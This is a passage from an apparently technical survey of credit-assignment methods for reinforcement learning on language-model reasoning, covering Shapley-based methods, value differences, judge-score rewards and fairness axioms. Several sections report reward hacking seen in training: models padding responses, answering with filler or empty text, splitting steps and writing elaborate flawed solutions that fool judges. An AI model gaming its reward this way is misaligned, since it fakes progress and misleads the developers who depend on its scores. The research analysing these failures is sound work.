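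The even split is the most informative comparison in the table because it divides the same reward and uses the same algorithm. SCAR beats it, which is good evidence that it matters which words get the credit. But an even split doesn't depend on the content of the text, so almost any sensible division should beat it. Value differences from the same reward model would have been a stronger baseline, and they need far fewer scores. If they did as well as SCAR, there would be no reason to average over orders.

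Cao and colleagues also plotted reward against GPU time for the summaries, using one run of each method. SCAR gained less reward per GPU-hour than the attention-based method when the units were tokens, but it reached a higher reward than the other methods in the same time when the units were phrases. Whether SCAR was worth the GPU time therefore depended on what counted as a player, which the axioms leave open.

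None of this transfers easily to reasoning, and Cao and colleagues themselves warn that SCAR may not suit checkers that evaluate only the final answer, as in mathematics.

### Search queries

OSPO trains a model to turn a shopper's vague request into a better search query. A search system then ranks products, and the reward is NDCG, a score between 0 and 1 that is higher when relevant products are near the top. OSPO divides the credit among the phrases of the query by averaging how much each phrase adds to the reward when it joins runs of neighbouring phrases. Each search takes little compute, and a typical query of five to eight phrases needs 13 to 40 searches.

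Nath and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on two sets of queries. OSPO scored 0.522 and GRPO 0.418 on Amazon shopping queries, and OSPO scored 0.436 and GRPO 0.379 on fashion queries. With a 3-billion-parameter model, OSPO scored 0.422 on the fashion queries, PPO 0.403 and GRPO 0.385. When they swapped in a search system that the 7-billion-parameter models hadn't trained with, OSPO still led clearly on Amazon queries (0.394 to 0.301) but only barely on fashion queries (0.190 to 0.184).

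They also trained models to summarize customers' tastes, assigning the shares to sentences of the reasoning. A judge model favoured OSPO over GRPO by 49.1% to 42.5%.

Although the method's name refers to Owen and Shapley, its formula computes neither value. Suppose a query has three phrases and is worth 1 if all three are present and 0 otherwise. The formula tests the middle phrase alone, with the first phrase and with the last. None of these makes a complete query, so the middle phrase gets zero. It would contribute only when added to the first and last phrases together, and the formula excludes that case because those two phrases aren't adjacent. The first and last phrases each complete the query when added to the other two, so each gets 1/3. After rescaling, the shares are 0.5, 0 and 0.5. Owen's value would give the middle phrase a third, or a quarter if it formed a group with one neighbour.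 In a longer query that needs every phrase, the formula also credits only the first and the last.

There is a second problem in how OSPO uses the shares. The multiplier for token t is

Aₜ = T × (share of token t) × Â

where T is the number of tokens, the shares add up to 1, and Â is GRPO's advantage for the whole response. Take three tokens with shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If Â is 1, the multipliers are 2.1, 0.6 and 0.3, which is sensible. If the response is worse than its group's average and Â is −1, they are −2.1, −0.6 and −0.3, so the most useful token gets the largest penalty. A harmful token with a negative share would even get a positive multiplier and become more likely. This happens because the shares divide the reward itself, which is positive even for a poor query, while Â can be negative.

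OSPO beat GRPO despite these faults, so its success may not depend on precise shares. A variant called OSPO-Rank ignores the sizes of the shares and uses only the order in which they rank the phrases. It scored 0.485 on Amazon queries, keeping nearly two thirds of OSPO's improvement over GRPO, and 0.399 on fashion queries, keeping about a third.

In a separate set of runs, Nath and colleagues varied which combinations of phrases OSPO evaluates. The best setting scored 0.782. When they also allowed combinations with gaps, which the Shapley value requires, the score fell to 0.113. They think such combinations spread credit over unrelated phrases. But a fall that large looks more like a breakdown in training than slightly worse credit. It may have happened because OSPO divides by the sum of the shares, which can be close to zero when positive and negative shares nearly cancel.

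### How much sampling a Shapley share needs

SCAR and OSPO can compute the value of any combination by running a scorer once. In mathematics, a developer has to estimate that value from sampled completions, so the estimated shares contain two kinds of error.

One source of error is the sampling of orders. With 20 steps there are far too many orders to try, so a developer averages over a random sample of them. Suppose all 20 steps are necessary for a reward of 1. In any single order, the last step gets the whole reward and the others get nothing. Each step's true share is 0.05, but its contribution in a random order has a standard deviation of 0.22. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 takes about 475 orders, each with up to 19 new coalitions to evaluate.

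The other error comes from the coalition values. A single completion is right or wrong, so its reward has a variance of 0.25 if the chance of success is 0.5. The difference between two such rewards has a variance of 0.5, about ten times the variance that the choice of order adds in the example.

Value differences avoid the error from sampling orders but not the larger error from sampling completions. With 20 steps, sampling m random orders with one completion per coalition takes about 20m completions, and so does sampling m completions from each point between the steps as written. Both methods then give similarly noisy estimates, so approximating Shapley values does not require far more computation than value differences. However, both require much more computation than GRPO.

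Ielanskyi and colleagues used 100 GPU-hours to estimate values by sampling for just 30 competition problems, with up to 40 segments per response. In one of their examples, the standard deviation of an estimate fell below 0.1 after about five completions. That is possible only where the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. Where its chance of success is 0.5, the standard deviation after five completions is 0.22, and reducing it to 0.1 takes 25 completions.

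Value differences still have one practical advantage. Their completions continue text that the model wrote, so a developer can also train on them. Completions that follow a chain with missing steps are much less useful for training.

### One coalition per episode

φ-PPO, the training method in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, reduces the cost by using a single random coalition to update all the shares. Li and colleagues choose a set of actions to replace, rerun the episode and record the fall in reward, f. If the set contains k of the n actions, and q is the probability of drawing a set of that size, the estimated shares are

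f / (kq) for each replaced action, and −f / ((n − k)q) for each of the others

The average of these estimates over many random sets is the Shapley value, but any one estimate can be far off. For example, if four actions must all be right and any replacement is wrong, each true share is 0.25. If the method happens to replace only the first action, it gives that action about 3.3 and the other three −1.1 each. These estimates add up to zero instead of the reward of 1, so budget balance holds only on average. Li and colleagues choose the probabilities q to keep the variance low, and they reduce it further with a learned value function, which adds some bias.

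The researchers tested φ-PPO on small artificial tasks without a language model. In the first, an agent takes 100 actions, and its first action determines whether its reward of 1 or 0 depends on its last action or on a coin flip. Without added noise, several older methods did as well as φ-PPO or better. With noise of standard deviation 3 added to every reward, φ-PPO beat all of them. Replaying each episode once doubled the simulation per episode, but φ-PPO needed at most a quarter as many episodes, so it used less simulation overall.

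This is because the original run and its replay share the same random noise wherever they coincide, so subtracting one reward from the other cancels that noise. The benefit comes from the replay, so value differences measured from replays in the same way should also have it. It would also be small in a chain of reasoning, where the only randomness is in what the model writes. Li and colleagues list deterministic environments among the cases where their method offers little advantage in learning speed.

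In the second task, the agent must make up to 25 correct moves in a row for a reward of 1, and it can stop at any move for a smaller reward. All methods started with one recorded success. Only φ-PPO still worked beyond ten moves, but it needed 16 replays per episode and did not reduce total simulation. It also performed much worse without a memory that picks out stretches of past episodes with large shares for further training. Ordinary PPO failed even with this memory.

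Even φ-PPO got worse as the chain grew. When every move has to be right, a replay with randomly chosen moves replaced nearly always earns no reward, so the estimates get noisier. Long derivations that depend on every step would probably have the same problem.

### Mathematical reasoning

SSVPO is the most direct test of Shapley-style credit in reasoning. It models a reasoning chain as growing by insertion, so the steps of a response can form chains in different orders. It calculates each step's sequential Shapley value from what the step adds to these chains, then uses that value to compute advantages for PPO.

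Li and colleagues, a different team from the one behind φ-PPO, report that SSVPO beat five other methods across seven benchmarks. Three of those methods, including GRPO, use only the outcome. The other two, VinePPO and SPO, estimate how much a step or a longer segment changes the chance of success. SSVPO improved accuracy by up to 11.6%, used up to 18.1% fewer tokens and made reasoning up to 1.6 times as efficient.

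This is the best evidence so far for Shapley-style credit for reasoning, because it includes a comparison with value-difference methods on the right kind of task. But "up to" refers to the most favourable comparison, so the lead over VinePPO may be much smaller. Besides using a different sharing rule from VinePPO, SSVPO also evaluates reordered chains and shortens responses, and either change alone could improve accuracy or save tokens.

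### The competition from value differences

*VinePPO* (2024) made value differences popular for language models. PPO relies on a network that predicts the chance of success from any point in a response. *VinePPO* reports that these networks predict poorly on reasoning tasks and rank alternative next steps barely better than chance. The method replaces their predictions with averages over sampled completions and otherwise keeps PPO unchanged. It outperformed PPO and other methods on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH, in less time. The time saved evidently depends on the set-up, since Singh and colleagues found that sampled values did worse than plain GRPO at equal training time.

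Because each segment needs its own completions, *Segment Policy Optimization*, by Guo, Xu and colleagues, proposes a method (SPO) that assigns credit to segments longer than a token but shorter than the full response.

RREDCoT estimates value differences from a reference solution instead of sampling. Ielanskyi and colleagues used it to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 500 steps, with responses of up to 25,000 tokens.

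| Test | Before training | GRPO | RREDCoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 69.2% | 85.0% | 90.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 42.9% | 60.0% | 58.3% |
| AIME 2026 | 26.7% | 44.2% | 47.5% |
| Minerva | 90.6% | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| MATH500 | 78.1% | 80.4% | 82.3% |

RREDCoT did better than GRPO on four of the five tests, but by small margins. An AIME test has 30 problems, so the largest lead, 5.8 points, amounts to fewer than two problems. RREDCoT also took 1.5 to 2 times as much computation and used information from a reference solution, which GRPO doesn't use. Still, the result is encouraging for long responses, which Singh and colleagues didn't test.

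Ielanskyi and colleagues also examined leave-one-out scores computed without the correct answer. These scores correlated strongly with the gradient each segment would produce anyway, so using them as training weights would be largely redundant. This criticism doesn't apply to SCAR or OSPO, whose shares depend on the reward.

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, take a failed response, go back to one well-chosen earlier step and let the model write four new endings. They compare the endings with one another, as GRPO does with full responses, and train the model only on the new text. The average reward of the endings estimates the value at the reset point, so each ending as a whole gets credit close to its value difference. The method does not divide this credit among the steps of an ending.

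They chose the reset point at random or by asking the model to find its first mistake. The table shows the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on 400 olympiad problems. Every method used eight training responses per problem. The eight don't include the failed response or the search for its mistake, but the new endings are shorter than full responses.

| Test | Before training | GRPO | Random reset | Reset before the mistake |
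|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.7 | 25.5 |
| StrategyQA | 71.4 | 69.5 | 69.6 | 74.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 65.8 | 66.1 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Physics | 26.6 | 26.9 | 39.8 | 45.5 |

Resetting before the mistake gave the best result on seven of ten tests with this model and on six of ten with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. Random resets helped Qwen but not OLMo, so overall they did about as well as GRPO. No method improved Qwen on olympiad mathematics, even though it trained on such problems, and the physics score varied by about 12 points between runs. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement comes from better credit for mathematical steps.

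The results are clearer on programming problems, where resetting before the mistake was two to three times as fast as GRPO or random resets at reaching the same pass rates. An audit with Claude Opus 4.5 showed that the model reset early enough about half the time. When it did, at least one of the four endings succeeded in 28.7% of cases, compared with 16.3% when the mistake was still in the text.

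Samanta and colleagues also have a theorem that explains why choosing the reset point helps. Suppose one position in ten offers a substantially better next step. If those positions are known, a method needs a hundredth of the samples that random resets need, and its guaranteed improvement per update is five times as large. No experiment has found an effect that large from choosing one sharing rule over another.

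### Has anyone changed only the sharing rule?

To isolate the effect of the Shapley value, an experiment would have to change only the rule for dividing the reward and keep the steps, their coalition values and the training algorithm fixed. Existing comparisons usually change something else as well.

| Comparison | What differs |
|---|---|
| SCAR and the even split | The division of the reward, and whether it uses scores of partial text |
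| OSPO and OSPO-Rank | The sizes of the shares, but not their ranking |
| φ-PPO and PPO | The division of the reward, the replays and the memory for past episodes |
| SSVPO and VinePPO | The sharing rule, the reordered chains and the shortening |
| VinePPO and PPO | The way of estimating values |

The last row shows that a controlled experiment is possible, but that experiment tests better estimates while keeping the same rule for turning them into credit. The closest thing to a direct comparison of sharing rules is theoretical and concerns whole responses. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) treats a group of responses to one problem as a team that should cover different lines of reasoning. If two responses follow the same line, removing either one loses nothing, so leave-one-out credit can miss the contribution of both. The Shapley value divides the credit equally between them. This is a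 good argument for rewarding a varied set of responses, but it doesn't carry over to repeated steps, because the model writes each response independently but writes a repeated step with the first version already in its context.

The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run with SCAR's set-up. One could keep its reward model, sentences and PPO settings, and train one model on Shapley shares, a second on value differences in the written order, and a third on value differences in the reverse order, which credit each sentence with what it adds to the sentences after it. The three rules differ only in the orders they average over, so any difference in the results would come from that choice, which the symmetry axiom determines. Each method should get the same computing time, so that the time saved by using value differences could go to more updates.

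## Which behaviour do different ways of scoring steps reinforce?

No experiment has changed only the sharing rule, so most of the evidence on how step credit affects a model's writing comes from experiments that train models on a judge's scores. These experiments show what models learn when they can earn credit without getting closer to the answer, but they don't test the Shapley value.

### Adding up the scores

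Suppose a judge gives four steps scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.9, for a total of 2.8. The model then adds a harmless fifth step, such as a remark that the calculation is complete, and the judge gives it 0.9, which raises the total to 3.7. With reward-to-go, the new step also adds 0.9 to the multiplier of every earlier step, so the faulty third step's multiplier rises from 1.1 to 2.0.

Adding a judge's step scores to the reward can quickly make a model less accurate. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems. With a reward for right answers only, its accuracy on the MATH test rose from 24.9% to 30.6%. When they added the judge's scores, accuracy was down to 11.2% after one pass through the training problems.

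In one response, the model was asked for the tenth term of a sequence. It wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.98 and 0.97, and then a long run of steps that each contained a single word or an emoji. The judge rated some of these steps as poor, scoring them only 0.12 to 0.20. But the scores were summed, so even a poor step increased the reward, and the response earned 146 in total.

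Cheng and colleagues saw training on summed scores collapse after 25 updates. By update 80, average accuracy on five tests was about 30%, compared with 39.5% before training. Rewarding verified answers on a tenth of the problems didn't prevent the collapse.

One of their training examples shows why the model came to discuss problems without solving them. The response has three planning steps, which the judge rated highly, and six solution steps, several of them wrong. Reward-to-go gave the planning steps multipliers of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and gave all six solution steps negative multipliers. Two of the solution steps were sound, but their multipliers were negative because errors followed them. The update therefore made planning more likely and solving less likely.

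### Keeping only the lowest score

PURE, the method that Cheng and colleagues propose, scores a response by its worst step. If rₜ is the judge's score for step t and w is the position of the lowest score, the multiplier for step t is

Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

In the four-step example, the minimum is 0.2 and stays 0.2 when the model adds the fifth step. The multipliers are 0.2 for the first three steps and 0 for the rest. The idea of using the minimum comes from choosing among finished solutions, which developers often rank by their lowest step score. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the same intuition to train judges from final answers alone.

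PURE uses a smooth version of the rule. It multiplies each score by a weight and then adds up the results as usual:

weight of step i = exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

The smaller T is, the more weight the lowest score gets. Cheng and colleagues illustrate the rule on the nine-step response with T = 1, which makes every multiplier negative and puts the largest penalty, −0.32, on the first wrong step. But they trained with T = 0.1, which gives −0.66 to each of the first five steps for the same scores, so the three good planning steps are penalised as much as the first error. The penalties are less precise than in the illustration, although the rule does stop rewarding plans that don't lead to a solution.

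The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests, using the best version of each model saved during training.

| Model | Before training | Verified answers only | PURE, judge only | PURE, judge and 10% verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

(The paper prints 49.3 for the judge-only Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but its five scores average 48.3.)

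The best result, 53.3, depends heavily on one test of 40 problems, AMC23, where the combined method scored 82.5%, compared with 60% for training on verified answers. On the other four tests, it led by an average of 0.6 points. The results for Qwen2.5-7B are more convincing, because the combined method led by 4 to 5 points on four of the five tests. Training with the judge also needed about 30% as many updates to reach a given accuracy on MATH.

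Without verified answers, using the minimum only delayed failure. Around update 270, the judge's scores rose while accuracy fell sharply, and something similar happened in every judge-only run. Verified answers didn't always prevent failure either. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight on the judge's scores, the model began writing long, repetitive responses that the answer checker still marked as correct, and training collapsed within five updates. Marking these responses as wrong didn't help much, because the model learned to repeat itself in different words, which the repetition detector missed.

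### Which axioms the minimum gives up

The minimum rule can be written as a cost-sharing problem. Each step's shortfall is 1 minus its score, and the cost of a group of steps is its largest shortfall. The four shortfalls are 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.1, so the cost of all four steps together is 0.8. Game theorists call this an airport game, because the largest plane determines how long a shared runway has to be.

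The strict minimum rule charges the whole 0.8 to step 3. It satisfies budget balance for this total and the dummy axiom, since a step with a perfect score is charged nothing. If two steps tie for the lowest score, charging only one of them violates symmetry, but the smooth version splits the charge between them.

The rule also violates additivity. Suppose one judge finds shortfalls of 0.8 and 0.6 in two steps, and another finds 0.1 and 0.5. Applied to each judge's cost table separately, the rule charges 0.8 to step 1 and 0.5 to step 2. If we add the two tables first, step 1 costs 0.9 alone, step 2 costs 1.1 alone, and both together cost 1.3. Step 2 now has the higher cost, so the rule charges it all 1.3.

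The most serious loss is budget balance with respect to the outcome reward. If every step scores 0.9, the response earns 0.9 even when the final answer is wrong.

In exchange, extra steps can't raise the total. This is because of how the scores are combined, so it holds whichever rule then divides the total among the steps. For example, the Shapley value of the same game doesn't assign everything to the worst step. It assigns the four steps 0.025, 0.075, 0.675 and 0.025. If the model adds the harmless fifth step, the total is still 0.8, and 0.67 of that still goes to step 3.

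The minimum also depends only on the worst step, so raising another step from 0.3 to 0.9 does not change the score while the worst one stays at 0.2. A correction comes after the error, so its multiplier is 0 and the response keeps the error's low score. Training with a judge alone therefore does not reward the model for correcting itself. Training with verified answers does, which may be part of why a small share of them helped.

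### Models that stop writing

Adding a step to a response raises a sum of positive scores but can never raise the minimum, so the safest way to keep the minimum high is to write almost nothing. In the judge-only runs, Cheng and colleagues' models ended up answering mathematics problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or an empty response. The judge scores each step from the text so far, so a step's score can't depend on whether a solution follows.

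Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, saw the same result with a different judge, using the lowest step score as the reward. Within 100 updates, their model answered every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This answer received a perfect score, although it solved none of the problems. The test was harsh because a 1.5-billion-parameter model was working on hard competition problems with no reward for right answers.

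A model can also write a full solution but stop dividing it into steps. Cheng and colleagues saw this when they subtracted the average step reward of the other responses from each step's reward. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) saw it too in *ScalePRM*, where they rewarded each correct step in a K-step solution with 1/K and also subtracted an average over steps. If that average is 0.2, four correct steps earn a total of 4 × (0.25 − 0.2) = 0.2, while the same text written as one step earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

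Rahman and colleagues saw the opposite when they rewarded the fraction of steps that the judge marked as correct. A solution with three correct steps and one wrong step scores 0.75, but splitting each correct step into three raises the score to 0.9. Their model broke simple operations into many small steps, and this reward gave the lowest accuracy of the four they compared. In another run, the model added an unrelated problem that it had already solved. The judge graded that problem and gave full marks, until the researchers required a single answer with nothing after it.

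### Clipping and differencing

Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies for padding. *Clipping* lowers every score by a threshold η and caps the result at zero:

min(rₖ − η, 0)

With η = 0.8, the judge can only take credit away. The scores of the four steps become 0, 0, −0.6 and 0, and a fifth step at 0.9 adds nothing.

*Differencing* subtracts the next step's score, so step k earns rₖ − rₖ₊₁. The second-to-last step keeps its full score and the last earns only the answer reward. The four steps then earn 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, apart from the answer reward. It looks odd that step 2 gets the most credit just before an error, but with reward-to-go the later scores cancel and the multiplier for each step except the last is

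α rₖ + R

where R is the answer reward and α the weight on the judge. So the method amounts to own-share weighting of the judge's scores, with the answer reward added for every step.

Gao and colleagues stress that the total is bounded, since it equals α r₁ + R, which includes only the first step's score. But PPO's update doesn't follow that total, because it ignores the effect of step k on the reward of step k − 1. The same omission biases Shapley shares, but it is useful here because without it the judge would have no influence after the first step.

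The reward still favours safe filler. If the judge gives a filler line 0.98 and a real step 0.90, the filler scores 0.08 higher. In these experiments the answer reward had five times the weight of the judge's score, so filler has the higher expected reward if it lowers the chance of a correct answer by less than 1.6 percentage points.

Both remedies stopped the collapse. The small model reached 30.3% with clipping, 30.7% with differencing and 31.4% with both, compared with 30.6% for the answer reward alone. Across six models that always chose their most likely token, the combination raised MATH scores by at most 0.9 points and lowered one model's score by 0.4 points. With random sampling, it raised scores by 0.4 to 1.8 points.

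A developer might clip scores from below, setting negative ones to zero, to avoid punishing any step in a successful response. In the earlier example of an error and its repair, this changes the value differences from −0.4 and +0.4 to 0 and +0.4, so the pair earns 0.4 although the model is back where it started. This breaks budget balance, and ten such detours would earn 4. With reward-to-go, even the error has a multiplier of 0.4. Capping the original differences at zero from above gives −0.4 and 0, which penalises detours but doesn't reward the repair.

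Selective Advantage, one of Rahman and colleagues' methods, has a similar asymmetry. In a solution that the judge accepts, steps marked correct get the full positive multiplier and steps marked wrong get zero, so the model isn't punished for an error but is rewarded for repairing it. In rejected solutions, only the wrong steps are punished. This method did best of the four, with an average accuracy of 44.0% on three tests, compared with 41.1% when every token got the judge's final verdict. Rahman and colleagues again describe splitting steps as the way to exploit it, and they don't mention deliberate errors.

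### Multiplying the chances of staying on track

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, tie the judge's scores to the outcome more closely. Their judge estimates hₜ, the probability that step t makes the right answer unreachable, given that no earlier step has done so. The reward for the step and the total are

rₜ = log(1 − hₜ), and Σ rₜ = log ∏ (1 − hₜ)

The product of the values 1 − hₜ is the judge's estimate of the probability that the final answer is right. This approach is called *conditional reward modelling*. If the values are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.9, the product is 0.130, and a fifth step at 0.9 lowers it to 0.117. Padding therefore lowers the score unless the judge is certain that it is harmless. Unlike the minimum, the product also falls with every doubtful step.

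They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward. The averages below are over six mathematics tests.

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary judge scores, summed | 36.9 |
| PURE, without verified answers | 42.2 |
| Conditional rewards, without verified answers | 48.5 |
| Verified answers only | 43.7 |
| Conditional rewards and verified answers | 49.7 |

With ordinary scores, the responses filled up with repeated phrases while accuracy fell. Conditional rewards avoided this and even outperformed rewards based on verified answers. About two thirds of that 4.9-point lead comes from two AIME tests of 30 problems each, and without them the lead falls to 2.3 points.

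The method seems to need both the logarithm and a judge whose training makes the product match the outcome. When Zhang and colleagues took logarithms of an ordinary judge's scores, responses became very short and accuracy averaged 35.3%. Using 1 − hₜ without the logarithm also failed.

Zhang and colleagues derive their reward from potential-based shaping, but its guarantee doesn't apply, because the potential isn't zero at the end of a response. The total reward is the judge's estimate of success, which a model could in principle raise without solving more problems. The evidence that the method resists exploitation is therefore experimental.

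They also report more self-reflection under conditional rewards, measured by counting expressions such as "wait", "however" and "let's check". These expressions became more common as accuracy rose, but the count doesn't distinguish successful corrections from habitual use of the expressions. The formula doesn't directly reward a correction, since no step can earn more than zero.

### Judges with blind spots

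A better way of combining scores can't correct for errors that the judge misses. Tiwari and colleagues also trained a model on a second judge, using its estimate of success after the last step as the reward. The estimate rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%, because the model had learned to write elaborate, flawed solutions. On new problems, training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641. When the researchers rephrased the solutions without changing the mathematics, the average fell to 0.472, so 43% of the gain came from style.

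*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) measures exactly how far a judge's score is from the truth, which researchers can't do in most domains. A model had to explain why a set of access rules allows or blocks a request, and a program listed every minimal set of features that determines the decision. The researchers then trained the model with an imperfect checker that tested only whether the cited features were sufficient. The checker's score reached 0.94, while the true quality of the explanations fell from 0.73 to 0.67. In one case the model cited eight features when three were enough, and the checker couldn't detect the excess. Training on the exact score raised true quality to 0.87. The explanations were lists of reasons, not chains of reasoning, but the experiment confirms that a model can pad its explanations when the scorer doesn't penalize padding.

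Checking the final answer also has a flaw, because it rewards right answers reached by wrong logic. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists this among the known forms of reward hacking. No way of dividing the outcome reward among the steps can remove this flaw, because the total reward is already wrong.

### Six rules and five behaviours

The next table compares the rules on five behaviours. Padding is adding a true but useless line, and restating is repeating an earlier result. Self-correction is making an error and then repairing it. Early setup is writing a line, such as an equation, that becomes useful later, and late checking is confirming an answer that was already right. O marks a result that researchers observed in training, and D marks one derived from the formula.

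The two judge-based rules use reward-to-go, as in the experiments. The other four divide the outcome reward of a correct response and use own-share weighting with exact values.

| Rule | Padding | Restating | Self-correction | Early setup | Late checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | Gets a full share but shrinks the others (D) | Gets a full share but shrinks the others (D) | Error and repair get equal shares (D) | Same share as any step (D) | Same share as any step (D) |
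| Sum of judge scores | Rewarded (O) | Rewarded (O) | Both lines add credit if scores are positive (D) | Rewarded more than solving (O) | Rewarded even if it finds nothing (D) |
| Minimum judge score | Can't raise the total (D) | Can't raise the total (D) | Repair earns nothing (D) | Can become the whole response (O) | Can't raise the total (D) |
| Value difference | Zero (D) | Zero (D) | Error punished, repair rewarded (D) | Rewarded for its immediate effect (D) | Zero (D) |
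| Shapley with deletion | Zero (D) | Shares credit with the original (D) | Error punished, repair rewarded, both at half strength (D) | Also gets part of what later steps add (D) | Rewarded if it could replace the solution (D) |
| Shapley with resampling | Zero, or negative if a fresh line would help (D) | Rewarded if the model often gets that result wrong (D) | Error punished, repair rewarded, both at half strength (D) | Rewarded if the model often gets the setup wrong (D) | Rewarded if it could replace a step the model often gets wrong (D) |

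All the observations concern judge scores. SSVPO's shorter responses don't count as evidence about Shapley shares, because the method shortens them deliberately.

The row for value differences looks best, but only if the values before each step are accurate and the last value is the checked outcome. If a judge supplies the last value too, the differences add up to the judge's final estimate minus its first one. Apart from the subtracted first estimate, this is the reward from which Tiwari and colleagues' model learned to write elaborate nonsense. Zhang points out more generally that a judge's scores are only predictions of credit until someone calibrates them against real continuations.

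## Are fairness axioms the right test for a training signal?

Developers who use Shapley shares usually argue that the shares are fair. Li and colleagues, for example, introduce the Shapley value as a way to distribute credit fairly among players, which in their case are the successive actions of a single agent. But fairness normally protects someone, such as the residents of Town A, who lose money if the town pays too much for the waterworks and may leave the project. Nobody loses anything when a line of algebra gets too small a share, because the line has no interests and can't leave. The update also changes parameters that the model uses to write every other line.

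*Compensation Design* (2026) considers a designer who must pay agents from a limited budget, where the agents have private costs of taking part. Dividing the money by the Shapley value can then leave the agents without any stable set of choices. Most earlier work on designing payoffs has no budget or private costs, and lets the designer choose what each agent tries to maximize. Training is much closer to the setting in this earlier work, because the developer sets the multipliers and does not have to compensate the steps.

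The best reply to this objection is that an axiom can be useful for reasons unrelated to fairness. Additivity, for instance, was always more of an accounting convenience than a moral principle. But each axiom then needs a new defence, because the uniqueness theorem requires all of them.

### Budget balance, dummy and additivity

In a training signal, budget balance leaves the objective unchanged. This is an advantage, but it doesn't ensure that the updates lead to the best policy, as we saw in the example where the worse last step received the larger share. Budget balance also isn't necessary, since the average update can point in the right direction whatever the multipliers add up to.

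The dummy axiom reduces noise. Suppose a model writes "Let me think", which leaves its chance of success at 0.5. If every line gets the reward minus the average reward, this one gets +0.5 in half of the responses and −0.5 in the other half. These updates cancel in the long run, but each one still moves the parameters. A multiplier of zero avoids that. The same argument supports a stronger rule, that a step should get zero whenever it doesn't change the chance of success at the point where the model writes it. Value differences satisfy this rule, but the Shapley value can break it. The repeated solution in the ticket chain doesn't change the chance of success when the model writes it, yet its Shapley share is 0.2.

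Additivity lets developers handle reward terms separately. If a developer adds a reward for brevity to the reward for a right answer, the gradient of the sum is the sum of the two gradients. Under an additive sharing rule, each step's share of the total is likewise the sum of its shares of the two rewards, so the developer can change the weight on brevity without recomputing the shares of either one. *It Pays to Brag?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) considers additivity harder to defend than budget balance or dummy when people divide credit for intellectual work, because the results being added may depend on one another. Additivity is easier to defend in training because the developer defines the objective as a sum.

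Still, training can work without additivity. GRPO breaks it by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose that, in a group of two responses, two reward functions each give one response 1 and the other 0. Normalizing the rewards separately gives the better response an advantage of 1 from each, or 2 in total. Adding the rewards before normalizing gives it an advantage of only 1.

These three defences apply to value differences at least as well as to the Shapley value. The case for preferring the Shapley value therefore rests on symmetry, or on the monotonicity axiom that Young used in place of additivity and dummy.

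### Better performance and more blame

Young's strong monotonicity requires that a player's share never fall when its contribution to every coalition rises. This doesn't guarantee a steady incentive to improve during training. The axiom allows what happened in the earlier example, where the better last step got a smaller share than the worse one because it was worth less alone.

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, divide blame among agents who act together over time. The total blame is the gap between the best possible result and the actual one. Their *performance monotonicity* condition deals with incentives directly by requiring that an agent never gets more blame after switching to a policy with an equal or better result while the others keep theirs. They prove that no method can satisfy this condition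 together with budget balance, symmetry and the dummy axiom.

A small example, which isn't from their paper, shows the conflict. Two agents earn 1 if both carry out a plan, and nothing if only agent 1 does. Agent 1 can instead play safe, which earns 0.2 whatever agent 2 does. Agent 2 fails to carry out its part. The table gives each agent's blame under two methods. The *marginal contribution* method blames each agent for the improvement it could have made alone.

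| Agent 1's choice | Result | Shapley value | Marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries out the plan | 0 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.2 and 1 |
| Plays safe | 0.2 | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0 and 0 |

Playing safe improves the result, but it quadruples agent 1's Shapley blame. Neither agent could now reach 1 alone, so the two split the shortfall equally. Marginal contribution gives agent 1 the right incentive, but the blame it assigns doesn't add up to the shortfall. The total is 1.2 for a shortfall of 1 in the top row, and 0 for a shortfall of 0.8 in the bottom row.

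Triantafyllou and colleagues found both problems in simulations. In a grid where one agent could override another's moves, the Shapley value didn't give that agent the least blame when it acted optimally. In another task, where four agents all chose the wrong action, marginal contribution assigned too much blame if any one of them could have fixed the result alone, and none if two had to change together. They proposed a compromise, *average participation*, which never assigns more than the total shortfall and satisfies a weaker form of performance monotonicity, but leaves part of the blame unassigned.

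The theorem doesn't apply directly to a chain of reasoning, because its players have separate policies. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) also notes that the earlier work concerns average performance, not particular events along the way. But the same conflict can arise between reasoning steps. It is easier to resolve there because a developer can give up budget balance and keep the incentive, while people who hold agents accountable may want the shares of blame to add up to the total.

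### When fair credit favours the worse choice

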